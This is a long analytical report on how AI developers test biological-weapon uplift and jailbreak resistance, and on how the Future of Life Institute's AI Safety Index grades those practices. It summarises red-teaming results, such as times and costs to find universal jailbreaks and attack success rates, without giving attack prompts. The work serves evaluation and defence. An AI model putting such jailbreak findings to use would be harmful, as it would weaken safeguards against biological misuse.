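Experts at the UK AI Security Institute adapt their attacks. They found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. FAR.AI did not check accuracy, so some of the answers it counted as successes could have been detailed but wrong.

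The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first model to answer a wide range of prohibited biology questions, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with the second model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

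The institute gives only one time for each model, and finding a jailbreak is partly luck. If the time to the first success follows an exponential distribution, like the wait for a random event, two equally strong systems would produce a ratio of at least 40 in this direction about 2% of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 40)). The improvement is therefore probably real, but under the same assumption the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. The institute also chose this pair to illustrate progress, so it may not be typical.

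Protection varied greatly by type of request. On the same model, the experts needed much longer to find a universal jailbreak for biology than for other subjects. Some developers add monitoring for a single subject, and biology is among the most heavily defended. This fits FAR.AI's failure to find universal biological jailbreaks for models that it easily jailbroke on other subjects. But protection was also uneven within subjects, and some models answered certain prohibited questions without any jailbreak.

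Among very recent releases, resistance also varied between developers. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some models, while specialists needed many hours to break others. The institute attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not clearly safer.

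In a more recent talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies reports that the team has broken every frontier model it tested, though dedicated work by developers has made this much harder. Examples include the seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent and the six-hour attack on GPT-5.5.

### The share of attacks that succeed

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how safely a model behaves in ordinary use and under attack. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades models on five levels from "Poor" to "Excellent". According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the jailbreak test applies the same criteria with and without an attack, so a difference between the two scores should reflect the attack.

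Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, summarizes results from a trial version of that test. Most models rated "good" or "very good" in ordinary use. Under attack, safety fell for all the models tested, according to the report's highlights, or for "nearly every" system, according to its fuller account, and some dropped by a full level or more. MLCommons identified the models only by number, so nobody can use these results to compare companies, and Stanford's summary gives no separate score for biology.

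The size of the drop in safety would be a poor basis for ranking models. A model whose failure rate rises from 1% to 5% under attack has a larger drop than one whose rate rises from 20% to 21%, but it is still much safer.

Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, publishes biology-specific results for named models. The biological misuse benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between Google and OpenAI is much narrower than in FAR.AI's test, though the models are newer and the measure is different. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 96% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

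One successful attempt is not a universal jailbreak, and an average success rate depends heavily on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. About three-quarters of participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. The same models would look safer in a contest that attracted more beginners.

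### How the yardsticks can disagree

Ranking the same models by money, expert time or the share of failures can give different orders. For example, suppose software tries random attacks on each of three hypothetical models, A, B and C, and drops any attack that fails on the first eight requests. A request costs 30 cents on A and B and 5 cents on C.

| Model | Attempts that succeed | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search | Expert time |
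|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | About $500 | 4 hours |
| B | 3% | Above $800 (none found in 1,000 attacks) | 2 hours |
| C | 2% | About $400 | 20 hours |

Model A has the lowest failure rate because it blocks almost every attack, but one attack in 200 works on nearly every question. Model B often answers a single question it should refuse, but it has the highest cost because none of the random attacks works broadly. An expert who learns from Model B's refusals can still break it in two hours. Model C has one universal weakness, which software finds after about 1,000 tries. That search is cheap at 5 cents a request, but a person would be unlikely to think of the attack.

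The right measure depends on the attacker. Cost is most relevant for someone with good software and little expertise, while expert time is most relevant for a skilled group. The share of failures is useful for tracking whether a product is improving, but it is less informative about the risk of biological weapons, because an attacker would need reliable answers to many questions. None of the three measures how much the answers would help an attacker.

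Two recent proposals go beyond these measures. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has suggested a common severity rating, similar to the one security researchers use for software flaws. The rating would depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals under common attacks with answers to harmless requests.

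### Ties between testers and developers

FAR.AI has worked with some of the companies it ranks. It attacked ChatGPT agent before OpenAI released the product. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, says it gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the results of a separate test on harmful persuasion. Newer models from all three then did better. FAR.AI also sent developers an unredacted copy of the leaderboard report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

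These contacts could make FAR.AI reluctant to embarrass a company, but it published very poor results for Google, one of the companies it had helped. The test's design is a bigger concern. FAR.AI built its minimum standard around attacks that existing defences can stop, and it names Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that had spent more than a year developing such defences, so their models were likely to do well. Choosing those attacks is fair for a minimum standard, but it makes the test less useful for finding weaknesses that the leading companies share.

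The UK AI Security Institute depends more directly on developers' cooperation. Companies give it early access and sometimes, as with ChatGPT agent, inside information. This helps it find serious weaknesses before release, but if one company shares more than another, the times it takes to break their systems aren't fully comparable. The institute says it doesn't aim to compare particular developers, and it didn't name the two models in its 40-fold comparison. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it means customers can't learn which company's safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

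The two testers are also linked. FAR.AI hosted Davies's talk, and he and Gleave both co-authored a paper on attacking safeguards. Their agreement is still fairly strong evidence that protection varies widely between developers, because one used automated attacks with a fixed pass mark and the other relied on experts who adapted as they went.

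## How the AI Safety Index reports the two practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies that make AI models, while FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute test the models themselves. It published its first AI Safety Index in 2024, and the fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Uplift trials and jailbreak tests are a small part of what the index grades, which also includes privacy, lobbying and military contracts, so a company's overall grade is a poor guide to either practice. The evidence published with the grades is much more useful, though it has some odd gaps.

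### How reviewers arrive at a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute began by writing evidence sheets that set out what each company had disclosed on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the material came from public documents such as system cards, research papers, policies and news reports. The institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey on subjects they publish little about, and five replied. The survey had sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices, but none on uplift trials, so reviewers relied mainly on what companies had chosen to publish about those trials.

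Seven outside experts, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded whole domains, not single indicators, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, so one reviewer could treat a missing uplift trial as a serious failure while another ignored it. Written justifications were optional.

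The institute converts the letters to numbers, with A worth 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F zero, and a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. If r reviewers grade domain d, and reviewer j gives it the grade g, then:

overall score = (1/6) × Σ over domains [ (1/r_d) × Σ over reviewers g_dj ]

Uplift trials and bug bounties are two of the six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain. If every reviewer weighted the six equally and a company's work on uplift trials improved from an F to an A, its domain score would rise by 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, about two steps on the letter scale. Its overall score would rise by only 0.11, usually too little to change the overall letter grade.

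The grading scale for this domain also combines the quality of a company's tests with the danger of its models. An A requires state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential". Read literally, the scale could give a company whose excellent trial found alarming uplift a lower grade than one whose equally good trial found none. Reviewers may not apply the wording so strictly, but a scale meant to reward testing would work better if it graded the tests separately from their results.

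### Uplift trials in three editions

For the uplift indicator, the institute checks whether a company used realistic tasks and participants with relevant expertise, tested its models without safety filters, and published its methods. It applies the indicator to one flagship model per company, which has produced a misleading history for Anthropic.

| Edition | Evidence up to | Finding on uplift trials | Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade |
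|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 24 June 2025 | Anthropic ran the only biological trials with human participants | C+ |
| Winter 2025 | 8 November 2025 | None for any of the eight flagship models | B |
| Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | None for any of the nine flagship models | C+ |

Anthropic reported trials for Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, though someone who read only these findings would conclude that it stopped running them in mid-2025. The Winter 2025 edition judged Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after Opus 4, and the institute stopped collecting evidence before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The Summer 2026 edition judged Opus 4.7, which had no trial of its own but came out shortly after the more capable Mythos Preview.

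The Winter 2025 report made the problem worse by overstating its evidence. In the summary, the Future of Life Institute accurately criticized Anthropic for having no uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment, but in the results chapter it stated that no company had conducted such trials at all. The evidence sheet covered only one model per company, so it supported only the narrower claim. The Summer 2025 finding should also be limited to the models assessed, because OpenAI and Meta had both published trials of earlier models in 2024.

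The Summer 2026 report was more careful, limiting its finding to the flagship models selected for the index. Its evidence sheet noted two earlier trials of Opus 4.6 and the shared laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it left out Anthropic's April trials of Mythos Preview, and Meta's entry did not mention the Llama 3 trial.

The sheet also treats Google's evidence inconsistently. Under dangerous capability evaluations, the Future of Life Institute lists preliminary results from the shared laboratory trial as part of the testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under uplift trials, it marks the same model "Not Mentioned" and says the trial was done previously. The inconsistency arose because Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, which cited the trial. Either treatment would be defensible, but a reviewer who read both entries would have had to work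 out whether Google deserved credit.

Judging each company by its current flagship keeps the comparison simple and stops a company from relying for years on a trial of an obsolete model. But trials take months to prepare, and companies now replace their flagships several times a year. A company that ran a trial on every second flagship could appear to repeatedly adopt and abandon good practice, even though its policy never changed.

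The institute could solve most of this with a rolling record of every trial each company reported in the previous 12 months, including the model, the number of participants and the result. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic would have had several entries. Google would have had the shared trial, and OpenAI would have had its novice quizzes for ChatGPT agent, with a note that OpenAI described no random assignment. The other six companies would have had no entries. Readers could judge whether an older result still applied.

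The grades have little connection to whether the index found a trial. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B in the edition that found no trial, then fell back to C+ in the next one, which also found none. OpenAI's grade followed a similar path, from C in Summer 2025 to B and then C+. The two grades may have moved together because of something the companies share, such as the reviewers. The panel grew from six people to eight for the Winter 2025 edition, then shrank to seven when two members left and one joined. Because the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much of the movement came from changes in the panel.

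### Jailbreaks in two domains

The index has no single indicator for resistance to jailbreaks. Its Risk Assessment domain mostly covers a company's efforts to find jailbreaks. Reviewers see whether the company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its models' behaviour and whether it lets outsiders test a model before release. The Current Harms domain covers how well the models resist jailbreaks, and there reviewers see the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

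In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute used more direct evidence, from a red-teaming challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and a security evaluation by Cisco. It urged DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute replaced both indicators because they were one-off tests that nobody could repeat on newer models. It used a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ran them on the latest models.

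The change made the results more current, but a smaller share of them now concerns jailbreaks. Of the six benchmarks in the Summer 2026 collection, one tests resistance to attacks on AI agents and another tests whether models refuse hazardous virology questions. The others measure overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text-based games. The table gives the scores on the first two, the average of all six, and the score on HarmBench, a jailbreak test in a separate Stanford collection.

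| Model | Attacks on agents (lower is better) | Hazardous virology questions (lower is better) | Average of six (lower is better) | HarmBench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 34.8 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 42.3 | 0.99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 47.1 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 54.5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | No result | 99.5 | 56.3 | 0.99 |
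| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 57.7 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 0.47 |

The Future of Life Institute describes the figures in the virology column as refusal rates, but also tells readers that lower scores are better. The numbers make sense only as the share of questions that a model did not refuse. On that reading, Opus 4.7 refused about 58% of the questions, GPT-5.5 refused 16%, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's models refused none. This fits Meta's finding that most models refuse few questions of this kind. The Institute mentions no jailbreak in its description, so the test appears to measure how models respond when asked directly.

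The averages can rank models in the wrong order for jailbreak resistance. Grok 4.3 has a better average than Gemini 3.1 Pro but did much worse when testers attacked it as an agent. It makes up the difference on the virology questions and the text-based games, where it behaved unusually well. HarmBench is also a weak guide to jailbreak resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 on it, but FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks for that model in a random search of 1,000 attacks.

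Reviewers also had to combine results from different models, so a company's column does not always describe a single product. For xAI, the evidence on dangerous capabilities is about Grok 4.1, while the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3. Z.ai's and Alibaba's entries have similar mismatches. The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's Muse Spark.

The bounty indicator has a different weakness. It mostly credits companies for having a programme, regardless of what the programme has achieved, because companies rarely publish figures on participation or results. The institute says it considers the "public availability of program rules and results", but its entries mainly describe the rules: what qualifies, what the company pays, who may take part and what they must keep secret. The entries don't include the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of jailbreaks they found.

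The evidence on outside testing is better, largely because the survey covers details that system cards often omit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that they gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of access before release. Both offer to pay their testers, although OpenAI said that some decline and that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also said that outside testing of its model finished after broad use inside the company, while Meta said its tests came before such use. The sheet lists only one outside tester for Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute, which tested cybersecurity and alignment, so the sheet contains no outside test of the model's biological safeguards.

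### What the letters hide

Readers who try to reproduce Anthropic's overall score from its six Summer 2026 grades will get the wrong answer:

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average of the letters | | 2.55 |
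| Published score | C+ | 2.66 |

The gap comes from rounding. The Future of Life Institute averages the exact domain scores and converts them to letters only for display. The Winter 2025 edition, which lists both, shows that the institute rounds down. Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment score of 2.68 became a C+, although a B- starts at 2.7. In Summer 2026, Anthropic's exact domain scores must have added up to about 15.96, while its letter grades add up to 15.3, so rounding removed an average of 0.11 points per domain.

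For Risk Assessment, rounding hides the order of the three leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in Summer 2026, which covers any score from 2.3 up to 2.7. The institute says OpenAI led the domain, but this edition leaves out the domain scores, which the previous one printed. The shared grade also doesn't show the considerable differences between the companies' practices. Anthropic has run a series of uplift trials and pays for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI has more outside testing in biology but no recent randomized trial, and Google has cited a shared trial but did not cover jailbreaks in its bounty.

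Elsewhere, the letters exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, which took it from just above the C+ boundary to just below it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for OpenAI. The scorecard also lists a C, but the institute's chapter on results still gives 2.28 as a C+. If five people had graded a domain, one of them could have caused the 0.03 drop by lowering OpenAI's grade in that domain by one full letter. A change this small is not evidence that the company's safety practices got worse.

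### Criticisms and the institute's replies

The index relies on what companies disclose, so it can penalize a company that did the work but kept it private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to separate poor transparency from poor practice. It tries to reduce the problem by using the survey and choosing indicators on which companies publish enough to compare. It also gives reviewers a summary of China's regulations, because Chinese companies often report to the state instead of the public. These steps help, but "Not Mentioned" on the uplift sheet still covers both companies that ran no trial and companies that didn't disclose one.

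The institute also cannot check what companies disclose. It assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. For one indicator, it looked for independent experts commissioned to verify each company's dangerous-capability tests and found no mention of any for the nine flagship models. If a company misreported the scores in an uplift trial, the index would probably repeat the error.

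Reviewers' discretion makes the grades hard to reproduce. The institute says this discretion lets experts judge what matters most, but concedes that it conflicts with full consistency between reviewers and that their backgrounds shape their views. The discretion is limited somewhat because reviewers grade companies against written standards rather than against each other. For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute also required at least three grades before it calculated a domain score. It could also publish the number of reviewers in each domain and the range of their grades without identifying anyone. The range would show whether a C+ reflected agreement or an average of two As and two Ds.

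Critics may object that an advocacy group should not grade the companies it wants regulated. When the Summer 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working". One indicator records whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to the Information Sharing domain, so a company can lose credit there for declining to cooperate with the institute or support its campaign.

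The institute responds that it leaves the scoring to outside experts, whom it selected for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. This limits its influence, but the institute still chooses the experts, companies and indicators, and writes the evidence sheets. Some reviewers also campaign on AI. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a youth organization that advocates regulation.

This objection matters less for uplift trials and bounties than for questions such as whether a company has a credible plan to control superintelligence. Anyone can compare an entry on a trial with the system card it cites. The mistakes on these subjects also don't all favour the institute's case for regulation. The Winter 2025 report understated Anthropic's work on trials, but the Summer 2026 report gave Meta too much credit for its bounty. The sheets are therefore a useful guide to the original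 documents, even for readers who distrust the grades.

### What other ratings cover

SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It examines how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility for decisions. Its ratings can therefore show whether a company has promised to act if a model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon, and how precisely it has defined that promise. They are not designed to show whether the company ran a trial to test for such help, or whether its safeguards withstood an attack.

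*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that the Summer 2025 edition of the index included SaferAI's own grades for safety frameworks. In the two later editions, the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do the scoring. SaferAI's ratings and the index's Safety Frameworks domain therefore overlap too much to be treated as independent.

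AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is more relevant to uplift and jailbreak testing because it evaluates what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman also runs AI Safety Claims, a site that tracks companies' safety claims. Neither project had been updated since September 2025 when the Future of Life Institute prepared its Summer 2026 edition. They don't cover flagship models released after September 2025, so they cannot be used to settle the disputed entries on Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The institute used AI Lab Watch mainly for its list of companies' safety research and added newer work itself.

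### Two standards for reporting tests

These ratings would be more reliable if companies reported their tests consistently. STREAM, a 2025 proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what a model report should include about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model was tested and how the testers drew out the model's ability. It should also give the results with their statistical uncertainty, compare them with human performance, and explain how they affected its conclusion about risk.

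A report that followed these recommendations would answer several questions that current system cards leave open, such as whether the ± figures in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial were standard deviations or standard errors, and how long OpenAI's testers spent attacking GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. But STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test.

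The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers address the risk that a detailed report could help an attacker. The public gets general information about a biological evaluation, while smaller, trusted groups get more sensitive material. This would let a developer share a hazardous finding with people who can act on it without publishing it. However, a developer could also use the tiers to withhold embarrassing results that would be safe to publish.

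The two proposals work best together because STREAM lists what a developer should report and the tiers determine who sees the hazardous parts. For an uplift trial, a developer could safely publish the number of people in each arm, their training, the model version, the safeguards in place, and the scores with their intervals. Only vetted reviewers would need the exact tasks, the scoring guide, and the participants' plans. The same split would work for jailbreak tests, with totals published and working attacks shown only to vetted reviewers.

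OpenAI published most of these public items for its 2024 trial, which shows that publishing them is practical. Anthropic, however, gave no scores for its June 2026 chemistry trial. The institute could record such differences by listing which items each company published. Two reviewers checking the same system card would then usually agree, and a company would know exactly what to disclose to improve its entry.

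## Where practices differ and why the variation matters

The table compares the practices of the nine companies in the index as of December 2026. Google's entries cover the Gemini 3 series, and the last row describes the public record on 3 June.

| Developer | Latest known uplift trial | Main tests used instead | Who attacks the safeguards | Bounty scope and top reward | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
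| Anthropic | Chemistry trial of Mythos 5, June 2026 | Expert red-teaming, long tasks, knowledge tests | Red-teamers and private bounty members | Universal biology jailbreaks; $35,000 each | Many trial scores, but no results from the current bounty |
| OpenAI | Novice quizzes, July 2025; last randomized trial, January 2024 | Question sets, expert red-teaming, outside capability tests | Red-teamers, UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI, private bounty members | Universal biology jailbreaks; $50,000 | Detailed capability scores, but no bounty results |
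| Google DeepMind | Shared laboratory trial, summer 2025 | Question sets, red-teaming against a web baseline | Specialists outside the model's development team | AI security flaws, not jailbreaks; $30,000 with bonuses | Risk conclusions and some scores, but no biological jailbreak rate |
| Meta | Llama 3 trial, 2024 | Question sets, computer-based tasks, bottleneck tasks | Meta, HandshakeAI, Scale AI | Privacy and security flaws; $30,000 | Detailed jailbreak results, but no scores from its trial |
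| xAI | None reported | Question sets | xAI, LatchBio | Security flaws only; about $20,000 | Scores and refusal rates, with little on method |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | None reported | No biology tests reported | Mostly outsiders, after release | No public programme found | Almost nothing on biological risk |

Every company in the table that has reported a trial has since moved towards tests without a control group. Amazon, which is not in the index, instead ran a larger trial after its first uplift studies. Bounties have grown in the meantime. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward in July, too late to be included in the index.

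The two companies that pay bounties for biological jailbreaks also made the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. This doesn't show that the bounties made the models more resistant, because FAR.AI tested only four models and both companies had spent more than a year building several layers of defence.

### The weakest available model

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker who meets a refusal from one model will probably try several others. Everyone's security therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. If an attacker always picks the cheapest model that is good enough, then:

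attacker's cost = the lowest cᵢ among the models capable enough to help

In July 2026, FAR.AI put the cost of jailbreaking at $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can use any of these models would choose the cheapest to jailbreak. If Anthropic and OpenAI doubled their figure to $28,000, the attacker would still pay $58. If xAI raised the cost for Grok 4.5 to $14,000, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278. The attacker would have to pay $14,000 only if jailbreaking Grok and Gemini both cost at least that much.

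Developers with the weakest safeguards should also find it easier to improve. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found involves a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet its minimum standard, which would give the weakest developers a commercial reason to improve.

These prices illustrate the logic, but biological help may cost a different amount. FAR.AI's announcement says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every subject it tested, while its technical report describes the attack as universal in at least one subject. The cost fell to $24 for cybersecurity alone.

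The argument also assumes that trying a well-defended model does nothing to hinder the attacker. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker may give up, settle for something less severe or attract attention before finding a vulnerable model. Suppose one of four models is weak, the attacker tries them in random order, and each strong model has a 20% chance of ending the attack. The attacker then reaches the weak model with probability (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) ÷ 4, or about 74%, so the strong models stop about a quarter of attackers. That benefit disappears if the attacker knows which model to try first, and publishing a ranking gives attackers that information.

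### Whether the weak model is capable enough

A cheap jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model can't help much. Suppose a weak model raises a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, while a strong one raises it to one in 100. A serious attacker would have good reason to pay $14,000 to jailbreak the strong model, so the strength of its safeguards would matter.

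Uplift trials can show which situation applies if they compare unprotected versions of several models on the same task. Anthropic's 2025 trial did this for two of its own models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Nobody has published such a comparison between Grok and its better-protected rivals. The proxy evidence gives no reason to assume that Grok is too weak to matter, since xAI reported a virology score for Grok 4.5 slightly above the one SecureBio later measured for GPT-6.2 Astra.

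The weakest-model argument is probably most convincing for novices and known weapons, because many models now have the relevant knowledge. It is less convincing for novel weapons, where the most capable models may offer help that others can't. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If weaker models can't provide the same help, Anthropic's safeguards matter against those attackers, whatever it costs to break Grok's. But a well-resourced group could afford $28,000 as easily as $14,000, so vetting users, detecting attacks and preventing theft of the model would matter more than raising the cost of automated attacks.

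### Models that people can download

Getting past an open-weight model's safeguards takes almost no effort, because users can remove its refusal training and run it without filters. They still need suitable hardware, but no company can ban their account. If such a model is capable enough, attackers can use it instead of a closed model, so improving the safeguards on every closed model would not make their task harder.

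A closed model's safeguards then protect only the extra help it gives:

protected uplift = uplift from the closed model − uplift from the best open-weight model

Meta's bottleneck tasks suggest that this difference can be small, since the strongest open-weight model did about as well as the unprotected Muse Spark. But these tasks tested the models alone, so they can't show how much either model would help a person.

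A three-arm trial could measure the difference directly. One group would have only the internet, the second would also have the open-weight model, and the third would have the internet and the closed model without safeguards. Reflection's trial compared two models only with each other, a problem that the internet-only group would avoid.

Open-weight models are also the easiest for outsiders to study. Researchers don't need the developer's permission, and a downloaded copy doesn't change during the experiment, which avoids a problem that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues. So even without trials by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the public could still get evidence about their models if someone else funded the work.

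### Thresholds, competition and silence

Differences in testing also matter because companies use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's flagship models have similar virology scores, but xAI called Grok 4.5's biological knowledge "sub-threshold", while OpenAI treats its flagship models as High.

Companies also label similar capabilities differently. In the thresholds the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, helping low-skilled people make known weapons counted as Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI. Someone who compared only the labels could think one company's model was much more dangerous.

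The forum warns that such subjective wording may make it hard to compare safety benchmarks across companies, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that sets a higher bar for "significant" help can justify weaker safeguards, and attackers may then seek out its model. A common trial would give companies a shared measurement, but they would still have to agree on how much uplift is too much.

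Competition may push companies to drop tests that delay a release. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large study with human participants can take months. A company that skips the study releases its model sooner, and its customers are unlikely to notice the omission. The AI Safety Index does little to counter this, because a better record on trials barely changes a company's overall score.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as they approached a dangerous level of capability. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. This shows that rivalry can affect a company's safety commitments, but a company gives up much more by promising to pause development than by running an experiment with a few dozen people.

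The evidence that competition caused companies to stop running trials is circumstantial. OpenAI described the expense and security problems of its 2024 study, Anthropic said some trials would not change its risk assessment, and Meta gave no reason. Tests that fit easily into a release schedule, such as SecureBio's assessments and the bounties, have continued more consistently. This suggests that time is a bigger obstacle than money, which is one reason to run trials on a separate schedule.

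The public also has trouble telling whether a developer is being careful or negligent. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Mistral Large 3 had a reported uplift trial of its own, but Anthropic had recently tested a more capable model, while Mistral reported no biology tests at all. Similarly, a biologist who gets a refusal from Fable 5 can't tell whether it reflects a measured danger or the extra caution Anthropic built into the safeguards at launch.

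Comparisons with a company's own previous model leave the same uncertainty. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. That could mean the attack success rate fell from 40% to 20%, or from 2% to 1%. Outsiders at least knew that GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so the claim was more informative than it would have been if only OpenAI had tested that model.

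### The value of a trial when safeguards are already on

Developers have a reasonable argument for not running every test on every model. A novice trial doesn't help a company choose safeguards if it will apply the same ones whatever the trial finds. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, and MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

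It can still show how much harm to expect if the safeguards fail. Once the earlier estimate allows for safeguards, the number of additional successful attacks is roughly:

N × q × b × Δp

As before, N × q is the number of attackers and Δp is how much the model raises their chance of success. The new term, b, is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Take the earlier hypothetical country with 300 potential attackers, and assume that all of them try to use the model:

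| Rise in each attacker's chance of success | Safeguards stop nobody | Safeguards stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.3 extra attacks | 0.003 |
| 5 percentage points | 15 | 0.15 |

A developer that knows only that its safeguards stop 99% of attackers can't tell which row it is in, yet the remaining risk is 50 times higher in the second row than in the first. Even with these safeguards, the second row has half as much risk as the first row has without any. The calculation probably understates the risk, because people who can break the safeguards may also be better at using the model.

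Once a company has switched its safeguards on, that information could help it decide how much to spend on preventing theft, which customers may use a version without classifiers, and how many harmless requests it is acceptable to block. A trial could justify loosening the filters that frustrate biologists if it ruled out a large uplift, or delaying wider access until the safeguards improved if it found one.

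The upper end of a trial's confidence interval would be useful as a pessimistic estimate of Δp, though the trial would not give an exact figure for a real attack because participants do harmless tasks and most trials are small. If that estimate were low even on an easy task with a helpful-only model, the company would have some evidence that a jailbreak would not be disastrous.

The argument for skipping trials is therefore strongest for minor updates and for novice trials whose result is already built into the safeguards. It is much weaker when a company is close to its next threshold, as Anthropic was with Mythos 5. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants, develop new tests for novel weapons with outside groups, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from the release of Opus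 4.8 in May 2026, before Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Different methods, shared trials and secrecy

Another argument for variation is that different methods catch different mistakes. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers turned off and found that the model relied on them. Rodriguez and colleagues found bad planning advice by reading participants' laboratory notebooks. If the industry settled on a single test, it could miss both kinds of problem.

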